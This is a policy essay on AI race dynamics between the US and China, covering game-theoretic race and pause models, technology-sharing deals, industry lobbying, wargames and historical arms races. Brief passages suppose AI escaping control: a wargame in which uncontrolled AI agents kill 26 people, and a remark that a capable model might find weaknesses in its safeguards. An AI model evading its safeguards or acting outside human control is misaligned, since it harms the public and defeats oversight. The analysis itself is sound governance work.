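One of their own examples shows how much the conclusion depends on the rival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States considers every outcome of a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. By the same figures, even an imperfect agreement would make holding back the better choice if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence by more than half, to below 10%.

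Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with a trust game, by adjusting the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma step by step:

| Step | Both hold back | Both race | One races alone | One holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view of the race | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A lead may not bring domination | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

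They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes. In the table's second row, making a joint race more dangerous leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, because a country still does better by racing alone (4) than by holding back with its rival (3). That changes only when racing alone becomes less attractive or cooperation becomes more attractive. They give racing alone a lower payoff because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. These reasons are plausible, but a government that expects one breakthrough to settle everything will not accept them.

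### Four possible outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a pause served each state's own interest. It models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause for long enough to make development as safe as possible. In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence later with no risk of catastrophe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both.

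The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

Three other quantities resemble those in the earlier race models: one state's lead, the uncertainty (how much luck affects who wins) and the winner's advantage, which works like enmity and is 1 if the winner takes everything. The fourth is the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. If it is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

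An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. In harmony, the only stable outcome is for both states to pause. In preemption, the only stable outcome is for both to race. In trust, both outcomes are stable. In subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The next table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part. The leader in the last column would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

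| Cost of catastrophe | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Harmony |
| 10 | Harmony | Harmony |

A pause is more likely when a catastrophe would do more damage. A large lead can make a pause more or less likely. The leader becomes willing to pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard may see a pause as its only chance to catch up.

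Between equal states, a joint pause becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of the prize. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a harm of 0.8 is enough, and doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. Promises to share the gains from AI would therefore make a pause easier to agree on, as would greater uncertainty about winning.

Governments act on the risk they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think perceived risk is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, and two events from 2023, the Bletchley summit on AI safety and President Biden's executive order. But President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so official concern can also fall.

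Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Two of this paper's other co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Readers can check the algebra for themselves, but these papers are not independent evidence that racing is dangerous.

### Safer racing makes agreement harder

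A simplified version of the model shows how safety investment affects the chances of a pause. It assumes that the states are equal, that the winner takes everything and that a state that races alone always wins. With C as the cost of catastrophe, the payoffs are:

- If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5.
- If one races alone, it gets 0.85 − 0.15C, and the state that paused gets −0.15C.
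- If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C.

A joint pause is stable if 0.5 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C, which holds once C reaches 0.35 / 0.15, or about 2.3. The formula in Roussel and colleagues' appendix gives the same figure under these assumptions. The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a trust game above it.

Now suppose that safety investment cuts the risk from racing to 5%. A state that races alone gets 0.95 − 0.05C, so a joint pause is stable only once C reaches 0.45 / 0.05, or 9. Even then, each state needs more confidence in the other:

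| | Racing carries a 15% risk | Racing carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of catastrophe at which a joint pause becomes stable | 2.3 | 9 |
| Chance the rival must have of pausing, if a catastrophe costs 10 | 27% | 90% |

Safety investment makes a race less deadly but makes an agreement to avoid it harder to sustain. Which effect matters more depends on how likely an agreement was to begin with. Suppose a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe without the investment and a 5% risk with it, while a lasting pause carries none. If the chance of a pause was 30%, the overall risk was 70% of 15%, or 10.5%, and the investment would lower it to 5% even if it eliminated the chance of a pause. If the chance of a pause was 80%, the overall risk was only 3%, and eliminating that chance would raise it to 5% despite the investment.

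The break-even point in this example is a two-thirds chance of a pause, because the investment removes two thirds of the risk. The United States and China are holding talks about AI but have not agreed to pause frontier development, and few people would put the chance of a lasting pause above two thirds. On these figures, safety investment is worth making now. The case would be weaker if an agreement were close and either side were nearly indifferent between signing and racing.

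The kind of safety investment matters too. In the full model, unlike the simplified version, precautions slow a racing state, so a state that races more carefully gains less of a head start on one that pauses. The table below uses the full formulas for equal states, with the same assumptions about luck and the prize as before. The last row goes beyond the paper by assuming that research makes racing safer without slowing it.

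| Risk from racing | A joint pause is stable above a cost of | A state pauses even if its rival races above a cost of |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5%, because racers take more precautions | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5%, because of research that costs no speed | 6.8 | 32 |

Precautions that take time, such as long tests before release, do little to reduce the chance of an agreement and in one respect increase it. Research that makes it safer to move at full speed reduces that chance much more. This is awkward for a policy that pairs growth with safety, because governments that want growth tend to prefer safety measures that don't slow them down.

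They can offset this by funding work that makes an agreement easier. Paying for checks on how other countries use their data centres would give each side more confidence in the other. Tests that reveal danger also help. If good tests raise officials' estimate of the risk from racing from 5% to 15%, the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable drops from 9 to 2.3 in the simplified version.

### Can anyone enforce a pause?

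Even states that want a pause need to know whether the other side is keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman discuss research by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. An inspection has to show that a country is complying without exposing its military secrets, and often no inspection does both.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be an exception, because other states could observe its large, separate data centres without learning much else. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing power. Inspectors who count chips from outside may also be unable to tell whether the chips are training models or serving customers.

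The other main worry is subversion, where the laggard signs an agreement and then races in secret after the leader slows down. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Both race because they share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize.

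This correctly describes one stable outcome in the simplified model. If the rival is racing, a state does better by racing too, however bad a catastrophe would be, because a state that pauses loses the prize and still faces the 15% risk. But if the harm from a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times the value of the prize, a joint pause is also stable, and the article gives no reason to think that governments would put the harm below that threshold. It does argue that trust alone won't be enough and that the rules of the game must change.

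### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The leader in AI could offer the laggard something better than a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a trade in which the leader shares some of its AI and the laggard stops trying to build the most powerful kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

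In their model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries one at a time. Any new discovery might turn out to be "transformative" AI, which greatly benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. The trade works as follows:

1. The leader continues its research, and the laggard does none.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery that it has already tested. The gap between them stays the same.
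3. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, the deal ends for good and the race resumes.

The laggard gets better AI every year without paying for research. The leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken, and fewer accidents happen because only one state is trying out new technology.

Paying the laggard cash to stop racing can fail where sharing technology would work. With cash, the gap widens as the leader advances, until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word.

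If ordinary AI is so valuable that the laggard would do research no matter how far behind it was, the trade may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one discovery behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader, and if it is three behind, the leader would rather stop sharing.

High stakes can also help. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race a quarter as bad in the same example, the leader was no longer worried enough to share, whatever the gap. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, lower stakes make a pause easier, because the leader only has to match its rival's restraint rather than share in return for it.

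Some of these deals can work even when monitoring is poor. If transformative AI is a long way off, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard has little to gain from secret research, so the leader can share without being able to detect cheating. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead share on a fixed schedule.

The main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968, after the superpowers added a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

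The example supports the idea but does not prove it. Alliances also persuaded countries to go without nuclear weapons, and some studies find that civilian assistance made countries more likely to seek them. At least one historian denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade.

Such a trade would let countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere combine growth and safety without a race. They would agree not to start frontier projects, which few of them could afford anyway, and in return would get a reliable supply of tested models for their hospitals and factories.

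China is a much harder case. It would have to accept that the United States would reach transformative AI first. The offer would also have to be generous. The best Chinese models are only about three months behind the best public American ones on Raschka's measure, so year-old American models would be worth little to China. The trade also removes a competitor without slowing the leader, whose own research can still cause a catastrophe. Stafford and Trager accept that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

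### Companies and the China argument

Governments may give up on agreement too early partly because companies tell them that China will never stop. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, companies have used the idea of an AI arms race with China since the mid-2010s to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, they have used it to ask for public investment and subsidies.

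Transformer gives further examples. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

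In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Later that year, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry. The fund opposes policies that it says would help China gain the upper hand.

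Some politicians repeat the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often spoke of rivalry between countries. They linked light regulation to American values, and several senators then did the same.

This evidence shows that companies use the China argument to seek policies that would benefit them, though the argument could still be true. The evidence consists mostly of statements and spending, so it does not show that the lobbying worked. To show that, researchers would need to find, for example, that legislators changed their votes after hearing the argument.

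People with no products to sell believed it too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios report that Biden administration officials told reporters privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning. The administration also imposed chip export controls that cost American companies sales.

Companies draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry with China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls behind, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

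Critics of the industry have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded research groups that Transformer says appear to have shaped Biden's China policy.

The main problem for a government that wants both growth and safety is that companies cite China both when they ask for data centres and government contracts and when they oppose safety tests. A government that accepts this argument as a reason for growth policy will find it harder to reject when companies use it against safety rules. It could reduce this problem by putting growth and safety measures in the same law, so that a company receives faster permits or subsidies only if it accepts the tests.

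## Simulation games and earlier technology races

In race models, competitors either calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well, but real officials may do neither. Games in which people act out an AI race give some idea of how people behave when a rival seems close. Earlier technology races do too, because historians now know much of what each side believed and what was true.

### Acting out an AI race

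In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn, the teams choose which research to pursue and take other actions, such as negotiating with a rival or spying on it, and facilitators decide the results. The facilitators have described the patterns they saw in 43 games over four years.

By their account, racing made the simulated world less stable, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, company and national interests clashed, and a sudden crisis could change the course of a game. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Their willingness to agree counts against the claim that rivals will never accept restraint, but the fragility of the agreements supports the worry that one side will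 sign and then cheat.

The evidence from the game comes from its facilitators' observations, with no comparison group. The designers also chose how fast AI improves in the game and how dangerous it is, so the finding that races are dangerous partly reflects the rules. Players lose nothing real if talks fail, and those who know Chinese politics mainly from Western news will play China as that news describes it.

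RAND, an American research institute, runs shorter exercises about crises involving AGI. In the standard format, 10 to 16 players spend two hours as senior American security officials advising the president. They discuss one crisis, learn how it has developed, and then discuss it again while notetakers record the discussion. RAND's Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play.

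*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario most relevant to racing. In six runs, players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had built what it considered AGI and asked for government support. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, both of which are growth policies.

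Players disagreed about how to treat China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players were also more aggressive if they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. This fits the race models, in which states take more risks when a small lead decides the outcome.

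In a second scenario, AI agents that nobody controls carry out a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, but players do not learn who is responsible until the second turn. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that players in all four runs wanted to know whether China was behind the attack. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war. If a runaway AI was to blame, they wanted to work with China quickly to stop it from spreading. They could not easily prepare for both, but they found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting power and water systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

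Defences against disease have the same advantage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten exercises with 119 participants and proposes capabilities including better biological surveillance and early warning.

Another set of exercises concerned governments with less influence over the most advanced models. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The model was government-backed, so the government at first had some power over the company responsible. In the second turn, a rival model with open weights appeared, and that power no longer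 helped much.

None of these exercises can show whether rival adoption is inevitable, because RAND wrote the rival's moves in advance. China launches its AGI programme in every run, regardless of what the players would have done to prevent it. The samples are also small and unrepresentative. Of the 50 players in the four cyberattack runs, 33 were analysts, not current or former officials. Smith and colleagues plan to wait for more runs before judging which policies are best. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know in a crisis than of what they would do.

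### An experiment with paid participants

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other company, under these rules:

1. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
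2. Each player earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20% chance of ending.
4. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2. If they tie, each gets 50.
5. A winner, or a player who ties, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

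The first three columns of the table follow from these rules, assuming a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column shows what participants did from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Average points each, both always Safe | Average points each, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

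When the maximum risk was 90%, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though a pair that always did so could expect to lose almost everything. The game's rules help explain why. If one player chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds and the other never does, the unsafe player wins with only a 10% chance of a setback, which raises that player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Each player therefore has a strong reason to choose Unsafe occasionally, and the other has a strong reason to respond.

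Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added it later, and two thirds of its members were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group. After the researchers allowed for such differences between the groups, the effect of maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

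The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But this could be because some pairs were more reckless than others. In an analysis that allowed for this, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

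The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

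The rules also encourage players who fall behind to choose Unsafe. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so one who expects to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in each round. The experiment left out harm from the loser's AI and harm to outsiders.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how many would have chosen Unsafe without one. A better test would include people who develop the technology alone and let some pairs sign an enforceable agreement. The current experiment offers modest evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation, but little evidence about how much competition contributes to it.

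### Rivals that were weaker than feared

Historical cases avoid some of these problems because the stakes were real. But the cases below are hand-picked, so while they show that fears about rivals have sometimes been wrong and sometimes right, they can't show how often. Other cases would leave a different impression. For instance, when President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, he feared that the Soviet Union would build one too, and Soviet scientists were already working on it.

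The American atomic bomb project began with fear of Germany. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion on the project and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

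By 1942, however, German officials had concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war. Germany spent only about a thousandth as much as the United States and never built a working reactor. The Allies learned how far behind Germany was in November 1944, when an intelligence team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project once he knew Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed.

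*Safety Not Guaranteed* uses the Manhattan Project to show how competition leads states to accept risks. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the United States took on such a project, but not why it went ahead with the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

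If the Allies had held back from building an atomic bomb in 1939 and Germany had pressed ahead, the Allies might have lost the war, so the American bomb project was a sensible precaution. By the end of 1944 the German threat no longer justified the project, but the war with Japan had become another reason to continue. The project also helped the Soviet Union, which the Americans had not set out to race. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed it.

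The same mistake is less likely with Chinese AI companies, which release their models, than with a secret government programme. The more useful lesson for AI is that a government starting a large project because of a rival should decide at the beginning what evidence about that rival would end it, because staff, budgets and new aims will keep it going.

The missile gap of the late 1950s shows how wrong an estimate of a rival can be. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to illustrate the danger of secrecy. American intelligence analysts estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

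By then, both sides had begun to react to the imagined race. In October 1961, an American official announced that the United States was well ahead. A year later, the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its lack of long-range ones and partly to protect Cuba from invasion. In doing so, it resembled the hostile laggard in the race models, which takes a dangerous gamble because it cannot win by waiting.

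The American build-up continued after the gap had disappeared, and the United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union responded with a much larger build-up. A 1972 agreement limited the Soviet Union to about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States to about 1,050. The false belief in a Soviet lead had helped create a real one, at least in numbers. Waiting a year or two for the photographs would have done the United States little harm, since it also had a much larger bomber force.

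False beliefs about AI could be just as dangerous. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. One such belief is that AGI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that this is unlikely because a state can hide and move its weapons, and nobody could test a perfect first strike in advance.

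Satellites are less useful for monitoring AI because they cannot show what a data centre is doing. Spending on better intelligence about foreign AI is therefore a safety investment, and it also helps governments avoid expensive mistakes in growth policy.

### A race that was not worth winning

In June 1963, just after the airline Pan Am took out options on the Anglo-French Concorde, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner too. Supporters expected a market for hundreds of aircraft and warned that staying out would leave that market to Europe and the Soviet Union. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. Congress stopped funding the project in March 1971 after the government had spent about $1 billion.

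The rivals went ahead, as supporters had predicted. But Pan Am and another American airline, TWA, gave up their Concorde options in 1973, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land the same year. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, with the British and French national airlines. The Soviet supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year. British and French taxpayers paid most of Concorde's development costs. Boeing, which would have built the American aircraft, sold slower jets around the world.

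Cancelling the American supersonic airliner eliminated thousands of jobs, mainly around Seattle, and wasted the money already spent. The United States did not lose a valuable market, because none existed. Leakage also seems to have been close to zero, since Europe and the Soviet Union had started before the American cancellation and neither expanded production to fill the gap. The United States could also make its rivals' product less valuable, because it controlled many of the routes and customers that Concorde needed.

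This comparison has little bearing on AI as a whole, which hospitals and companies already pay to use. It is more relevant to particular projects, such as a national model that a government subsidises mainly because its neighbours have one. A rival may well build such a model and still gain nothing, so a government should seek separate evidence that the rival will go ahead and that the rival will benefit.

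### A rival that carried on

In November 1969, President Nixon gave up American biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable, that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, and that American research might help poorer countries develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States continued its defensive work, including vaccine research. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no system of inspections.

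The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that appeared to make ordinary medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected cheating, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not learn the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

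The Soviet side had false beliefs too. According to scientists who later left the programme, officials assumed that the United States was still making biological weapons and that its renunciation was a trick. American restraint did not persuade them because nobody could prove it was real.

Of the cases here, the Soviet biological weapons programme best supports the premise that a rival will continue whatever a country does, but it gives little support for copying the rival. The programme began before the United States renounced its biological weapons, and there is no good evidence that it would have been smaller if the United States had kept them. An American programme would not have prevented the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which killed at least 66 people after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory, and it would have created a risk of similar accidents in the United States. *Safety Not Guaranteed*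 notes that diseases escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times.

The United States gave up little by showing restraint in this case. It already had a stronger deterrent, and vaccines and disease monitoring help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks. Its main mistake was relying on a treaty without inspections, which left it unaware of a large danger. After the Soviet collapse, it paid to help former weapons scientists find peaceful work.

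Civilian and military AI may be the same software, just as a vaccine factory can look much like a bioweapons factory. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore consider ordinary arms control a poor fit for AI and suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel instead. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks, and companies would join to gain access to profitable markets.

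The comparison is weaker on what a country gives up. The United States could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, but a country that gave up frontier AI development might have no substitute if a rival used a stronger model for cyberattacks or to take over whole industries. The biological weapons case therefore supports restraint most strongly for narrow, dangerous uses of AI that add little to a country's strength.

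### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals can also help each other be careful. In 1960, members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, sometimes with a single American soldier on guard. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. A crew cannot use a locked weapon until it receives the right code.

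The locks were cheap compared with the weapons. The main objection was that they could slow a response, because commanders feared that a lock might fail or the code might not arrive during an attack. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, President Eisenhower had earlier made the opposite choice and secretly allowed commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons without contacting him if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this raised the risk of an accidental war. The American navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles for decades.

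American officials realised that they would also be safer if Soviet weapons had locks. A Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, and in 1971 the United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union, which developed its own system. But when China asked for help with locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because the details could reveal too much about American weapon design. After 2001, the United States spent tens of millions of dollars helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but again did not share the locks. Some Pakistani officials feared that American equipment would contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

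These decisions suggest countries can share the idea behind a safety measure even when they won't share the device. In AI, a laboratory could tell its rivals which dangerous behaviours to test for, and how, without revealing how it built its model. A rival would probably trust a method it could check and rebuild itself more than a finished tool from abroad.

The locks may also have led to some risk compensation. By reducing the risk of theft or unauthorised use, they made it easier for the United States to keep thousands of nuclear weapons in allied countries.

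A safeguard on an advanced AI system is harder to trust than a lock on a bomb. Engineers can test the lock on one bomb and install it on thousands of identical ones. AI developers would have to repeat much of their testing for each new model, and a capable model, unlike a bomb, might find weaknesses in its safeguards that the testers had missed.

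## What safety costs in speed, money and public support

Race models use an assumed figure for the safety-performance tradeoff, but some evidence was available by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Moonshot had each held back something they could have released, and had published part of what they lost by doing so. OpenAI had also learned how an accident affects a company's schedule.

### An estimate of what safety rules cost

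In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried in 2025 to work out how much safety rules would reduce the American lead. His estimate runs as follows:

1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. Alexander takes this to be worth a lead of one to two years, or between half a model generation and a whole one (GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example).
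2. The best-known safety bills of the time were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would make the largest developers publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the answer was yes.
3. The tests are cheap. Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company, against $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6. Testing therefore adds a thousandth to the cost at most.
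4. People who work in AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested 1% of training costs for everything.
5. He expects safety campaigners to ask next for outside audits and for chips that report their location, and he adds another 1% for these.
6. If training costs 2% more, a tenfold advantage falls to about 9.8.

Alexander compares this with the effect of chip sales, using projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In 2026, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if no chips were smuggled, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it also sold China advanced chips directly. Even if safety rules had five times the effect he estimates, they would only reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.1 times. Politicians who oppose safety rules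 because of China but support chip sales are therefore worrying about the smaller of the two effects.

He also thinks safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and the precautions that contain a dangerous model also keep out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

The 1% figure is the weakest. It comes from conversations with laboratory staff and combines money with delay. A company that has to spend 2% more can often find the money and finish the same model on the same day, but extra spending can't recover a month spent waiting for a test result.

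### The estimate against a shorter lead

By December 2026 the lead looked much shorter than one to two years. It was 93 days by Raschka's measure and several months longer by others.

We can convert costs into delays using Alexander's figures. If a tenfold advantage is worth 365 to 730 days, a rule that raises training costs by a fraction x sets back a company with a fixed budget by log₁₀(1 + x) times that many days. The table applies this formula, which is not Alexander's, to several costs.

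| Added cost of training | Tenfold advantage falls to | Time lost | Share of a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 3–6 days | 3–7% |
| 10% | 9.1 | 15–30 days | 16–32% |
| 20% | 8.3 | 29–58 days | 31–62% |
| 100% | 5 | 110–220 days | More than all of it |

Alexander's main conclusion holds at his own figure of 2%. The last column may overstate the loss, because it combines his exchange rate with the shorter lead. If ten times the computing power now gives a lead of only 93 days, a 2% rise in costs shortens that lead by less than a day.

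Delay is more serious than he allowed for. A two-week pause uses up between 2% and 4% of a lead of one to two years, but 15% of a 93-day lead. It also matters whether the delay interrupts training. If a laboratory tests each finished model for two weeks while it trains the next one, its public models arrive two weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. If it stops training for two weeks in each of four model generations a year, it loses 56 days a year. A rival that maintained its own pace would close a 93-day gap in about 20 months.

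Ordinary technical progress can outweigh all of this. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of its current model, it claimed that the new design got 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, according to The Decoder. If American laboratories had no matching improvement, it would cut a tenfold American advantage to fourfold, about 46 times the effect of Alexander's 2% on his scale. But Moonshot published a technical report and some of its software, so American laboratories could learn from the design. Kimi K3 also remained well behind the best Western models in hacking and mathematics, though it came close to them on popular tests.

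### Removing a dangerous skill

Moonshot has published the clearest measurement of what a safety measure does to a model. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

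| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the new model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its gain over the old model. The new model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so a criminal who downloads it gets a much better hacking tool than Moonshot offered before.

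The cuts seem to have weakened the model's other skills only slightly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run code, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot gave no coding score for the version without the cuts, so they may have lowered the score somewhat. The cuts also make the model less useful to defenders, because the skills that let a model exploit a flaw also help a company find its own flaws first.

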